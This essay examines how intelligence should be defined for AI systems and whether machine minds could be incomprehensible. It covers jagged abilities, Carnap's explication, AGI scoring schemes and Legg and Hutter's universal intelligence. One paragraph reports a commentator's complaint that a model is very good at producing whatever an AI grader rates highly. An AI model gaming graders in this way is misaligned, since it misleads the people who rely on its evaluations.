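# Redefining Intelligence for Machines, and Whether Some Machine Minds Are Beyond Human Understanding

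## The two questions and the terms they need

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the effort to build machines that can do what people need intelligence to do, such as proving theorems, writing software or holding a conversation. Since the field began, philosophers and computer scientists have disagreed about what "intelligence" should mean for a machine. The disagreement has become practical because systems now on sale outperform specialists at some tasks and fail at others that most people find easy. Two questions remain open. The first is whether people should revise the concept of intelligence, which they developed to describe one another. The second is whether some machine minds might work in a way that no human could ever understand.

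GPT-6 Astra, launched in September 2026 by OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, is a good example. According to OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, the model scored 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems, and had already helped to solve long-standing open problems. Vals AI, a firm that tests AI models, had the same model play the video game Minecraft for 141 hours, and it got further than any other AI system in that test. Then a creeper (a monster that explodes) destroyed the chest that held its valuables and the bed that marked its restarting point, according to *Изкуственият интелект GPT-6 Astra бе взривен в игра*, a report in the Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa. A child who plays the game would grumble and start collecting again, but Astra spent the next several hours doing little except growing potatoes, while viewers of the live stream urged it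 to speed up. Vals wrote that the model seemed defeated, a description based on how it looked to people watching rather than on any measurement of its mood.

Cases like the one in the video game are common. The Irish Times' *How ‘jagged intelligence’ can reframe the AI debate* (2026) describes a man who needed to take his car to a repair shop 50 metres away and asked several chatbots whether to walk or drive. They told him to walk. Stanford HAI's *Technical Performance*, a chapter of its yearly AI survey, compares a model's gold-medal score at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad with results on a test of reading clocks with hands, where the best model was right about half the time and people about 90% of the time. (The medal winner and the clock reader may be different systems, so this comparison is weaker evidence than Astra's case.) The unevenness also appears within single subjects.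 In October 2026 OpenAI published results on 372 open mathematical problems, but *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) points out that the company had given the model about 4,000. Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, call such systems "jagged", while the philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, use the term "strange intelligence".

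Whether Astra is more intelligent than a twelve-year-old depends on whether they are asked to prove theorems or play Minecraft, and this dependence on the task is the problem with the concept of intelligence. The doubt about whether humans can understand such a system comes instead from the shorthand Astra developed while solving ARC-AGI-3, a set of game-like puzzles that come without instructions. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. Astra planned those actions in its shorthand, and *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (Marcus, 2026) reproduces a sample that begins "L8: hub q2 (8↓). Lengths: 14=1…". Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the AI companies, found it disappointing that scientists still know so little about how the system works.

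### Definitions, measures and new concepts

A definition of intelligence states what intelligence is, and a measure is a procedure for finding how much of it something has. People often confuse the two when they argue about a test score. Astra, for example, scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 in the standard set-up, which removes the model's reasoning after every move, and 99.9% in a set-up that lets it keep that reasoning. Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* stresses that the model was the same in both runs. Which score is fairer depends partly on whether memory from one move to the next belongs to the thing whose intelligence is in question, and more testing cannot settle that because it is a matter of definition.

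The same score can also support opposite verdicts under different definitions. OpenAI's charter reserves the term artificial general intelligence (AGI) for "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Researchers at Google DeepMind, whom Chilson and Schwitzgebel quote, mean AI that is at least as capable as humans at most cognitive tasks. A model that needed a person to direct each step could meet DeepMind's definition but not OpenAI's. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, suggested at the launch that people may one day date the creation of AGI to about this model, so it matters which definition he had in mind. Sometimes the test itself is faulty, which is a reason to fix the test, not to change the concept. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), for example, cites a review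 that judged 42% of the questions in GSM8K, a popular set of school arithmetic problems, to be invalid.

Changing the concept is a different job, and the philosopher Rudolf Carnap (1891–1970) gave it a name, explication. To explicate a vague concept is to replace it with a more exact one that does the needed work better. Carnap asked four things of the replacement:

- Similarity: it should serve in most of the cases where people used the old concept.
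- Exactness: it should have explicit rules of use, or at least clearer ones than before.
- Fruitfulness: it should help people to state general laws or theorems.
- Simplicity: it should be as simple as the other three allow.

His example was replacing the everyday concept of warmth, which depends on how things feel, with temperature, a number given by a thermometer. The two concepts are similar because the thing that feels warmer usually has the higher temperature. Thermometers make the new concept exact. It is fruitful because it appears in physical laws, such as the one relating the pressure, volume and temperature of a gas, and both the laws and the rules for using a thermometer are simple.

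Carnap did not require much similarity between a concept and its replacement. Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methodology* explains that he was content for biologists to stop counting whales as fish, as everyone once had, because a concept without whales served their research better. On his view, no replacement is the correct one; each is better or worse for some purpose, and several can exist side by side. A proposed definition of intelligence therefore has to come with a statement of its purpose. People are likely to disagree over a definition that placed a dolphin, a chess program and a professor on one scale, because it might be very fruitful and still count things as intelligent that hardly anyone would call intelligent now.

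P. F. Strawson, an Oxford philosopher, objected in 1963 that replacing an everyday concept with a scientific one changes the subject and does not solve a philosophical problem about the everyday concept. Pinder (2018), in *On Strawson's critique of explication as a method in philosophy*, illustrates the argument with a plate that feels warm to Jessica and cold to Luke. Nothing can be both warm and cold, and there seems to be no reason to say that just one of them is mistaken, so the plate apparently cannot be warm or cold at all, which is absurd. Replacing "is warm" with "has a high temperature" removes the puzzle, since a thermometer will show that one of the two is wrong. But it does not explain where the original reasoning went wrong, or why it looked sound.

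Carnap answered by comparing ordinary language to a pocketknife, which is useful for many purposes. Nobody accuses a bacteriologist of dodging the problem of how to use a pocketknife when she cuts her specimens with a microtome, an instrument for cutting very thin slices. The philosopher Patrick Maher, whom Pinder quotes, pointed out that the comparison is weak because the bacteriologist's problem was never about the pocketknife.

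Both men have a point about intelligence. A manager deciding whether to leave Astra unsupervised for a month is like the bacteriologist. She needs a concept that predicts performance, and the everyday word predicts it badly. Someone puzzled that one system can seem brilliant and dense in the same afternoon is asking about the everyday concept, the pocketknife, and a new definition will not resolve the puzzle. Pinder adds a qualification that removes much of the conflict. Strawson's charge of changing the subject applies only when the new concept replaces the old one. Someone can introduce a technical concept of intelligence alongside the everyday one without changing the subject, so long as she says which she is using.

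### What is inside the machine

Whether people could understand a machine mind depends on what the machine contains, which takes a few terms to describe. A neural network is a very large calculation. Numbers representing words or the pixels of an image go in, pass through many layers of simple units, and come out as other numbers. Each unit typically multiplies the numbers it receives by stored values, called weights, adds the results, and passes on a number based on the sum. A training program, rather than a person, sets the weights by adjusting them gradually over a huge number of examples until the outputs are good.

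The number that a unit passes on is its activation. Weights normally stay fixed once training ends, while activations change with every input. A representation is a pattern in the activations that tracks some feature of the input and that the network uses in its computation. *Xeno-Interpretability* (Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, 2026) gives a standard example from Word2Vec, an early system that turned words into lists of numbers. Subtracting the list for "man" from the list for "king" and adding the list for "woman" gives a result close to the list for "queen", so the numbers evidently tracked something about sex and rank. To find out whether a network also uses such a pattern, researchers alter the pattern and check whether the output changes.

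A large language model is a neural network that has learned to guess the next word from an enormous amount of text, and it writes by making one guess after another. In *How a Simple Puzzle Reveals the Jagged Edge of AI's Abilities*, Bhatia (2026) built a miniature one to show how guessing might become a skill. He wrote out solutions of the 15 puzzle, the game of sliding numbered tiles into order, as sentences in a language of 17 symbols. The first sixteen symbols of each sentence give the starting board. Each later symbol is a move, so a model that guesses the next "word" is guessing the next move, until a full stop marks the puzzle as solved.

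Many current models also write a chain of thought, which is intermediate text they produce before they answer or act. People can often read it, but the computation happens in the activations, and the text may not be a full or accurate account of it. Interpretability research tries to find out what a network represents and how it computes. Much of it starts from a human concept. For example, researchers label statements as true or false and look for activations that separate the two groups. Pierucci and colleagues point out that such methods are especially good at finding concepts people already have, which leaves open what else a network may represent.

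Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue what people intend and to act by acceptable values. A system can be very capable and still badly aligned. In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, Zvi Mowshowitz complains that GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but has great difficulty working out what the user wanted, and that it is very good at producing whatever an AI grader will rate highly. This is one commentator's judgement of one product, but it describes the kind of failure that counts as bad alignment.

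### Four things "incomprehensible" can mean

People who call an AI system incomprehensible may mean that it is opaque, which is to say that nobody understands it yet, but nothing shows that it can't be understood. Astra's shorthand turned out to be incomprehensible only in this sense. ARC Prize, the organisation that runs the test, worked out that the line about the hub recorded the current level, the direction part of the puzzle pointed and the lengths of its mechanisms.

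They may mean instead that it is unsurveyable, meaning that a person can understand any one step but cannot take in the whole. A national tax code is like this. The solution that OpenAI announced in September 2026 to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations for fluid flow, may be another example. Mathematicians believe the machine-written proof is correct, but it runs to 166 dense pages. James Maynard of Oxford says in NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) that it has been very difficult to get any human understanding from the proof. Javier Gómez-Serrano, another mathematician, thinks it could be useful after serious rewriting, so some of the difficulty may just be due to bad exposition.

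A computer can establish that a proof holds even if no person ever understands why. Of the 372 results that OpenAI published in October, Leech and colleagues count 42% with a complete certificate in Lean, a language in which a computer can verify every step of a proof. Somebody still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the original problem, and nobody had done so when Leech and colleagues wrote.

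A much stronger claim is that a machine's thinking is untranslatable because it rests on a distinction for which humans have no adequate concept and cannot acquire one. An example of such a distinction is hard to give, since explaining it would show that humans can understand it. A dog's limits illustrate the idea. A dog can learn that a certain kind of envelope makes its owner unhappy, but it cannot learn what a mortgage is. A gap in vocabulary is not enough to make a distinction untranslatable. Russian has separate words for lighter and darker blue, *goluboy* and *siniy*, and English speakers can learn the difference even though English uses one word for both.

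Pierucci and colleagues argue that language models may use distinctions for which no adequate human concept exists, and they leave it to experiment whether any trained model does. Researchers might locate the pattern a model uses to make such a distinction, measure it and predict the effects of changing it, but still be unable to say what it is about. The pattern would be untranslatable only if no human could acquire the concept, and the fact that no human has it today does not show that. Most people who speak of alien minds are claiming neither that humans lack a concept nor that they could never acquire it, but something weaker. For example, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI calls advanced AI an "alien mind" in an essay, and Pierucci and colleagues take him to mean its origin and its unusual mix of abilities.

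Finally, people may mean an experience they cannot imagine. Someone born without a sense of smell can learn all the chemistry of coffee and which nerves respond to it. Her theory may be complete, but she will still not know what coffee smells like. Whether AI systems have any experiences is a separate, disputed question.

Evidence for one of these is not evidence for another. Gómez-Serrano suggests rewriting the Navier–Stokes proof for human readers, which he would hardly do if he thought it used a concept they could not acquire. So the fact that the proof exhausts its readers is not evidence that it is untranslatable. When interpretability researchers fail to decipher a pattern of activations, their failure is evidence that the pattern is untranslatable only to the extent that their methods would have worked on a pattern people could understand. And finding an untranslatable representation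 would not show that the machine felt anything.

An answer about the word "intelligence" also doesn't settle the question about understanding. A person can keep the everyday concept, judge Astra by what people can do, and still think that some of what happens in its activations is untranslatable, because comparing performances doesn't take the inner workings into account. Someone else can replace the everyday concept with one that fits any agent, and expect patient research to make every such agent intelligible.

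## The case for keeping the human yardstick

Keeping the human yardstick means judging a machine's intelligence by comparing what it does with what people can do. People disagree about whether a chatbot or an octopus is intelligent, but hardly anyone doubts that humans are, so a definition based on humans starts from a case almost everyone accepts. Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, go further and call humans the only existing example of general intelligence. By contrast, *Natural, Artificial, and Human Intelligences* (2025), a review of research on people, animals and machines, rejects the idea that human intelligence differs in kind from that of many animals. But the yardstick only requires humans to be the clearest example of intelligence, even if they aren't the only one.

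Teachers and employers already use the word "intelligent" to compare people and to guess what they will be able to do. When a company says its model has human-level intelligence, customers expect it to do what a capable person can do, even if the engineers meant something else. A firm considering giving a clerk's work to a machine wants to know how the machine compares with the clerk.

The remaining argument is that a fixed human standard keeps the debate fair. Suppose a sceptic says that machines aren't intelligent because they can't play chess like a grandmaster. When a machine beats the world champion, he replies that chess never took intelligence, and he later says the same of translation and bar exams. No machine could prove him wrong, because he changes the definition whenever one gets close. If he had to name a human standard in advance and stick to it, his claim could turn out to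 be false. The same rule would stop a company from lowering the standard until its own product passed.

### The AI effect

Researchers use the term "AI effect" for this habit of discounting a skill as a sign of intelligence once a machine has it. John McCarthy, who named the field in the 1950s, reputedly complained that as soon as something works, nobody calls it AI any more.

Alan Turing, the British computing pioneer, proposed a fixed human standard in 1950. In his test, a judge exchanges typed messages with an unseen person and an unseen machine, then decides which is the person. The machine passes if the judge can't reliably tell. Turing meant the test to replace the question of whether machines can think, which he considered too vague to answer. In March 2025, researchers at the University of California San Diego reported that judges took GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model, for the human 73% of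 the time, more often than they picked the real people. Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence* points out that the result barely made the news.

Chess, too, served as a stand-in for thinking until 1997, when IBM's computer Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov. After that, it mattered much less in arguments about intelligence. According to Scientific American, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter thinks people redefine "real intelligence" in this way to preserve their own distinction.

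Hofstadter's explanation doesn't fit every case. Many people had assumed that a machine would need general intelligence to beat Kasparov, but Deep Blue beat him and could do nothing except play chess. They learned that chess was a poor measure of machine intelligence, and people can discard a poor measure without changing their definition of intelligence. Turing's test has a similar weakness, since the result depends on the judge as well as the machine. In *How do we know how smart AI systems are?* (2023), the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell recalls ELIZA, a 1960s program that filled in sentence templates and still convinced some users that it understood them. She adds that a chatbot with little intelligence passed a staged Turing test in 2014.

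The complaint is much stronger when critics demand of machines what they would never demand of a person. Scientific American notes, with some irony, that after Deep Blue people came to expect machines to do doctoral-level mathematics, write prizewinning fiction and make a fortune on the stock market, a standard almost nobody could meet.

### Turning human psychology into a score

Hendrycks and colleagues try to specify the human standard. They define AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a ...". They take their list of abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, the model behind most modern intelligence tests.

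Psychologists built that model by giving people many tests and using a statistical method called factor analysis to find groups of tests on which the same people did well. Someone who can repeat a long string of digits can usually repeat a long list of words too, so both tasks count as short-term memory. The resulting model has general intelligence at the top, broad abilities below it, and more than 80 narrow abilities at the bottom. The psychologist Kevin McGrew, one of Hendrycks's co-authors, had tabulated 16 broad abilities. As *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) explains, Hendrycks's team left out six physical or sensory ones, such as smell and touch, and made ten domains from the rest.

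Each domain is worth 10 points, so a perfect score is 100%. Hendrycks and colleagues gave these scores to two OpenAI models:

| Domain | Example of a task | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Say what happens if you drop a glass bottle on concrete | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find the typing errors in a passage | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Solve problems from arithmetic to calculus | 4 | 10 |
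| On-the-spot reasoning | Plan a trip that fits a set of flights and dates | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Add a number to a list, then reverse the list | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Recall what a user discussed yesterday | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List many uses for a pencil | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Find the way through a maze | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Repeat a rhythm | 0 | 6 |
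| Speed | Respond at once to a signal | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27%** | **57%** |

The domains are divided into parts. Retrieval, for example, is worth 10 points, six for producing ideas quickly and four for not making things up. Both models scored four on the first part and zero on the second. One question in the second part asks how Napoleon won his South African campaign, and the right answer is that he never fought one.

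Hendrycks and colleagues consider the zeros for storage the most important. They compare a model that can't keep what it learns to a person with amnesia. They warn that engineers can disguise the problem by letting the model hold a very long document in view while it works, but they expect this to break down on work that takes days or weeks. They advise publishing the whole profile along with the total, because a system with 90% overall and zero for storage would still be badly impaired.

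In August 2026, Hendrycks and colleagues still listed scores for only GPT-4 and GPT-5 on the project's web page. The 57% therefore describes a model that was then a year old and can't be used to rate GPT-6 Astra. Anyone may apply the scheme to a newer model. It is a list of tasks rather than a fixed set of questions, and people grade the answers by hand, so they can use the best tests available at the time, but two graders may disagree.

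Psychologists developed the ability model to describe people, so they didn't design it to make AI look good or bad. But *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a review of AGI definitions, distinguishes the model from the choices made later for AI, including how to adapt and weight the tests. Hendrycks and colleagues concede that equal weights are one option among many, and critics who think any single scale is arbitrary treat this as a more serious problem. The review also finds that the definition leaves out acting independently and doesn't settle whether a system qualifies if it performs well only when someone prompts it.

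### The standards people apply to one another

In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a commentary in Nature, four academics used the human yardstick to reach the opposite verdict and answered yes (Chen, Belkin and colleagues, 2026). Their main principle is that nobody should ask more of a machine than of a person. In the words of lead author Eddy Keming Chen, "insofar as individual humans possess general intelligence, current LLMs [large language models] do too."

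According to Erika Johnson, writing for the University of California, Chen and colleagues begin by saying that general intelligence takes both breadth, meaning ability in several areas such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning, and depth, meaning strong performance within them. They then remove requirements that people don't meet or don't need. A person can be intelligent without being perfect, mastering every subject or being superhuman, and an intelligent system doesn't have to work the way a human brain does.

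They then look at the evidence in levels, as they think people do when judging one another:

- Turing-test level: basic literacy and adequate conversation.
- Expert level: gold medals at olympiads, doctoral-level problems in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning.
- Superhuman level: revolutionary scientific breakthroughs.

They argue that current models have reached the Turing-test and expert levels. The superhuman level can't be a condition of intelligence because so few people reach it.

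Chen and colleagues answer objections with the same principle. They argue that chatbots can be intelligent even though they invent facts, because people have false memories and biases and we still call them intelligent. They also argue that intelligence doesn't require a body, noting that Stephen Hawking communicated almost entirely through text and synthesised speech. They don't count independence as part of intelligence, though they think it makes responsible design more urgent.

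Chen and colleagues differ from Hendrycks and colleagues mostly in how they treat a serious gap in ability. Hendrycks's team requires a machine to match a well-educated adult in every domain, so a model that remembers nothing from yesterday fails. Chen and colleagues ask for strong performance across many areas, so such a model can still qualify. Both groups call their requirement the human standard, and we can't tell from everyday usage which of them is right.

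Nature published at least two replies. Marcus, who is also one of Hendrycks's co-authors, wrote one with Walter Quattrociocchi and Valerio Capraro, and gives a longer version in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*. The three argue that Chen and colleagues have themselves moved the goalposts. They say AGI originally meant robust, flexible competence in unfamiliar situations, and only seems to have arrived because people now accept high test scores instead.

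They also object to judging intelligence by behaviour alone. In 1964 Herrnstein and Loveland trained pigeons to pick out photographs with people in them, and the birds then sorted photographs they had never seen. Marcus and his co-authors don't think this shows that pigeons can reason flexibly outside that task. A machine might likewise give the same answers as a person without having the abilities that usually produce them.

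Part of their case has quickly become outdated. They played down AI's mathematical successes as solutions to isolated problems, some of which had gone unsolved mainly because they were obscure. It is hard to say that of OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof, if the proof is correct. Their doubt about AI's reliability in unfamiliar conditions has held up better. Astra spent hours farming potatoes after one explosion, which is just the sort of failure they had in mind.

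In *AI and the human mind*, Alfredo Vannacci (2026) replies that nobody fully understands how human minds produce intelligent behaviour, and that the concept of intelligence came from humans. Engineers built language models, however, and know that they work by predicting text. He argues that this mechanism is enough to explain what the models do, so there's no need to add intelligence to the explanation. To establish AGI, someone would have to show that a system's behaviour goes beyond what its known mechanism can explain.

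I doubt that any computer could meet this condition. Whatever a program does follows from its code, its stored numbers and its inputs, so some mechanism will always account for it. Vannacci allows that AGI is possible in principle, but under his test no result could refute the claim that machines are not intelligent, which is the problem defenders of a fixed human standard wanted to avoid. Knowing that a model predicts text also doesn't explain how it solves a particular problem. Leon Bergen, one of Chen's co-authors, told Johnson that "we do not understand why we were successful".

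### When a definition decides who gets paid

For several years, a good deal of money depended on what AGI meant. Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019, and the two companies agreed that Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology if OpenAI achieved AGI. Willison (2026) traces the clause's later history in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*. The definition of AGI in OpenAI's charter, based on economically valuable work, was too loose for a contract. In December 2024 The Information, a technology news site, reported that the companies had agreed to treat AGI as achieved when OpenAI had systems able to earn its early investors about $100 billion in profit. A profit threshold is easier to check, but it doesn't measure general intelligence. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that the iPhone has earned billions without being generally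 intelligent.

In October 2025 the companies changed the terms again, as OpenAI (2025) announced in *The next chapter of the Microsoft–OpenAI partnership*. An independent panel of experts would now have to verify any claim by OpenAI to have reached AGI. If the panel confirmed the claim, OpenAI would stop sharing revenue with Microsoft, and Microsoft would lose its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods, which would otherwise last until 2030. Microsoft would keep its rights to the models until 2032 either way.

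OpenAI's announcement gave no test for the panel to use, so billions of dollars could have depended on who sat on it. Experts who followed Hendrycks and colleagues would have rejected GPT-5, which scored 57%, while experts persuaded by Chen and colleagues might have approved a model released only months later.

The panel probably no longer has this job. In April 2026, *The next phase of the Microsoft OpenAI partnership* (OpenAI, 2026) announced that OpenAI's payments to Microsoft would run through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". The announcement doesn't mention AGI or the panel, but Willison and analysts at Directions on Microsoft (2026) both read that phrase as ending the AGI clause.

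### Whether the human standard is fair

People's abilities are uneven too. A blind historian would lose all 10 points for visual processing on Hendrycks's scale and some of those for working memory, so she would score below 90%, yet nobody would conclude that she lacked general intelligence. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that 100% represents someone who has mastered everything on the list, not just anyone with a college degree, so using it as a pass mark would hold machines to a standard that most educated adults don't meet.

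A defender could lower the pass mark, but would then have to decide which gaps to allow, and human examples don't help much with that. A person with severe amnesia may reason and talk as well as ever, and their family wouldn't say they had stopped being intelligent, but most employers couldn't leave them in charge of a project for a month. If a model has the same gap, Chen and colleagues can fairly call it intelligent, and Hendrycks and colleagues can fairly warn that it can't do what we expect of an intelligent adult. We use the word "intelligent" for both judgements because in people they usually go together.

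### Whether a human test measures the same thing in a machine

Examiners rarely need to spell out their assumptions about people, such as that a candidate hasn't memorised a vast collection of past questions. Mitchell describes a coding test on which GPT-4 did much better on problems published before 2021, when its training data ended, than on later ones. It had probably seen some of the earlier problems.

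Another assumption is that someone who answers a question correctly can answer a very similar one. After a business school professor gave ChatGPT an A+ for an exam answer, Mitchell asked it a differently worded question about the same idea, and its reply was incoherent. Machines can also pick up accidental clues. In one study, an AI system that seemed to recognise skin cancer relied partly on whether the photograph included a ruler, because pictures of harmless growths tended not to include one.

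Mitchell was writing in 2023, and newer models may well pass the particular questions that GPT-4 failed. Better experiments can deal with much of the problem. Hendrycks and colleagues, for example, recommend rewording questions to detect whether a model has trained on the test.

Even if nobody cheated and every question were new, there would be a harder problem, which is that a machine's abilities may not go together the way a person's do. A short intelligence test is informative about a person because human abilities tend to go together. Psychologists found the groupings in the Cattell-Horn-Carroll model by testing humans, and a machine's abilities may group differently. A teacher who knows only that a pupil is excellent at calculus can safely assume that he can remember yesterday's lesson, but GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and none for storing new memories.

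There is some evidence that machine abilities are correlated too. Hendrycks and colleagues cite Ilić and Gignac (2024) and Ren and colleagues (2024), who found that a range of AI abilities rise with the amount of computing used in training. This suggests that larger models tend to be better at many things. It doesn't show that their abilities form the same groups as ours, or that a high score on a human test predicts the same things in a model as in a person.

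People and models can give the same answer but judge in different ways. Marcus and his co-authors describe an experiment by Loru and colleagues (2025), who had people and language models rate the reliability of news sources under identical conditions. The ratings often agreed, but when the evidence was thin or mixed, people tended to hold back while the models gave confident verdicts. An examiner who checked only the ratings would have missed this difference, which could matter a great deal to someone relying on the model to judge a poorly supported story.

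## The case for a definition that does not mention humans

Examiners have trouble testing machines because they make assumptions that hold only for people, and psychologists have had the same problem with animals for much longer. Rats learn some relationships far more easily by smell than by their other senses, so a rat that fails a visual puzzle might solve an equivalent one based on smell. Psychologists also can't tell a rat what the task is. Measuring intelligence by the number of surviving offspring would avoid both problems, but it might rank bacteria as the most intelligent life on Earth.

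In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) wanted to compare humans, dogs, flies, robots and chatbots on one scale. An IQ score was unsuitable because it only ranks a person within a group, and the group of existing machines keeps changing. Their definition had to cover human intelligence without depending on having eyes, wanting food or being made of neurons.

### Turning a sentence into a formula

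Legg and Hutter looked for what well-known psychologists' definitions of human intelligence had in common. Most describe someone coping successfully with surroundings they don't fully know. *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence* (2006) reduces this to "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". An agent is whatever acts, and an environment is whatever it has to deal with, from noughts and crosses to a whole world.

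The agent and the environment take turns. The environment supplies an observation and a reward, a number from 0 to 1, and the agent responds with an action. A trainer can use rewards such as food to teach a task to a rat, which can't follow instructions. In one of Legg and Hutter's examples, a player guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads, and keeps the coins if the guess is right. With fair coins, the best policy is to always guess one head. If the coins are biased, an intelligent player will notice after a while and change the guess.

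An intelligent agent has to do well in many environments, so Legg and Hutter include every environment whose probabilities a computer could calculate. There are infinitely many of these, and they can't all get equal shares of a finite total, so some have to count for more than others. Legg and Hutter give simpler environments more weight, following Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Intelligence tests already rely on this principle. Most people asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8 say 10. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also produces 2, 4, 6 and 8 when k is 1, 2, 3 and 4, but its next number is 58. An examiner marks 58 wrong only because the rule behind it is needlessly complicated. When simple environments count for more, agents that try simple rules first will score well on average.

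Legg and Hutter measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a thing. A string of a trillion zeros is very simple by this standard, because a short program can print a zero a trillion times. A list of a trillion random coin tosses almost certainly has no program much shorter than the list itself. The computer chosen to run these programs is called the reference machine.

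The resulting measure, universal intelligence, is a sum over all the environments:

**Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)**

- π (pi) is the agent, meaning a rule that picks the next action from everything that has happened so far.
- μ (mu) is one environment, and Σ means adding up the results for all of them.
- K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment on the reference machine.
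- 2^(−K(μ)) is the environment's weight. It is 1/2 for a one-bit environment, 1/4 for two bits and 1/1,024 for ten, so each extra bit halves it.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment. Legg and Hutter admit only environments in which the total can't exceed 1.
- Υ (upsilon) is the agent's universal intelligence.

Deep Blue gets a very low score because it can only play chess, which has a small weight because its rules take many bits to describe. A crude program that keeps a table of which actions have brought the most reward, and usually repeats the best one, scores higher because it can exploit simple regularities in almost any environment.

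Legg and Hutter don't know how a person would score. People should do well in very simple environments, but much of the human brain is specialised for information from the human senses, and the two suggest that a person may not score that high compared with some learning algorithms. If so, the new concept would conflict with the everyday one about humans, the only case on which almost everyone agrees. Carnap allowed an explication to depart a long way from ordinary usage, so he might have accepted this conflict, but only if the new concept was useful enough to justify it.

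### Two machines, two rankings

The formula doesn't mention humans, but somebody has to choose the reference machine, and the choice can change the ranking. Suppose that there are only three environments. One is the coin game. In another, the agent earns a reward whenever it does the opposite of what it did last time. The third is a playground slide, where the agent gives up a small reward now to climb and gets a larger one on the way down. With some invented rewards for two agents, A and B, the figures might look like this:

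| Environment | Agent A's reward | Agent B's reward | Length and weight on machine 1 | Length and weight on machine 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coin game | 0.9 | 0.4 | 1 bit, 1/2 | 3 bits, 1/8 |
| Alternating | 0.2 | 0.8 | 2 bits, 1/4 | 2 bits, 1/4 |
| Slide | 0.2 | 0.8 | 3 bits, 1/8 | 1 bit, 1/2 |
| **A's universal intelligence** | | | **0.525** | **0.2625** |
| **B's universal intelligence** | | | **0.5** | **0.65** |

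On machine 1, agent A scores 0.9 × 1/2 + 0.2 × 1/4 + 0.2 × 1/8 = 0.525 and narrowly beats B. On machine 2, which might have a built-in command for slides, B wins easily. Only the language describing the games has changed; the agents and the games are the same.

Mathematicians who use Kolmogorov complexity can usually ignore the choice of reference machine. Any general-purpose computer can imitate any other if it has a translation program, so changing machines alters the length of an object's shortest description by at most the length of a translator. Twenty extra bits hardly matter when that description is a billion bits long. But in Legg and Hutter's sum, each weight depends exponentially on the length, so twenty bits change a weight by a factor of about a million. Legg and Hutter acknowledged in 2007 that a new reference machine could change the relative intelligence of agents.

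Hutter later helped show how serious the problem is. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, studied AIXI, a theoretical agent that no real computer could run. AIXI considers every computable environment that fits its experience so far, gives more weight to the simpler ones, and takes the action with the best expected reward. It achieves the highest possible universal intelligence, but only if it uses the same reference machine as the examiner.

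Leike and Hutter constructed a reference machine that makes one environment very easy to describe. In that environment, an agent that ever departs from a certain routine receives no reward again. If AIXI is built on this machine, it starts out almost certain that the threat is real. It follows the routine unless it expects almost no reward from doing so, and it never discovers that the threat is false because testing it seems too dangerous. If the routine is a foolish one, AIXI's score on an ordinary reference machine can be as close as you like to the minimum. Conversely, for any program, even one that does nothing, there is a reference machine that gives it a score as close as you like to the maximum. Leike and Hutter conclude that universal intelligence is "entirely subjective".

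A defender can reply that nobody would choose such a machine. Leike and Hutter agree that their machines are unnatural, and Legg and Hutter had already suggested using only simple reference machines. Legg and Hutter expected that switching between simple machines would make little difference to the scores of very capable agents, and they found that the ranking of their simple example agents wasn't particularly sensitive to which natural reference machine was used. So the 2015 result doesn't show that sensible examiners would often disagree. They would probably all rank Deep Blue below the crude learner.

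But it is hard to say what makes a machine simple or natural, because a machine's simplicity also has to be measured on some machine. In 2010 Markus Müller tried to identify the most natural computers by how easily computers can simulate one another, but he found that the calculation has no stable answer. Requiring short translation programs doesn't solve the problem either. The rigged machine can keep AIXI in its routine until its expected reward falls to 0.01 and still need only seven extra bits to imitate an ordinary machine. A program that translates in the other direction has to describe the routine, but a routine such as "do nothing" takes few bits to describe.

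An examiner comparing agents as close as A and B would therefore have to defend the choice of machine. The obvious defence is that the machine gives short descriptions to the environments that matter. But the examiner would then have to say to whom they matter, and if the answer is people, the test again relies on a human standard.

### A quantity that no computer can calculate

Even if everyone agreed on a reference machine, nobody could calculate an agent's universal intelligence exactly. To be sure that a program is the shortest one for something, a computer would have to rule out every shorter one. Some of those never stop, and no general method can identify them all in advance.

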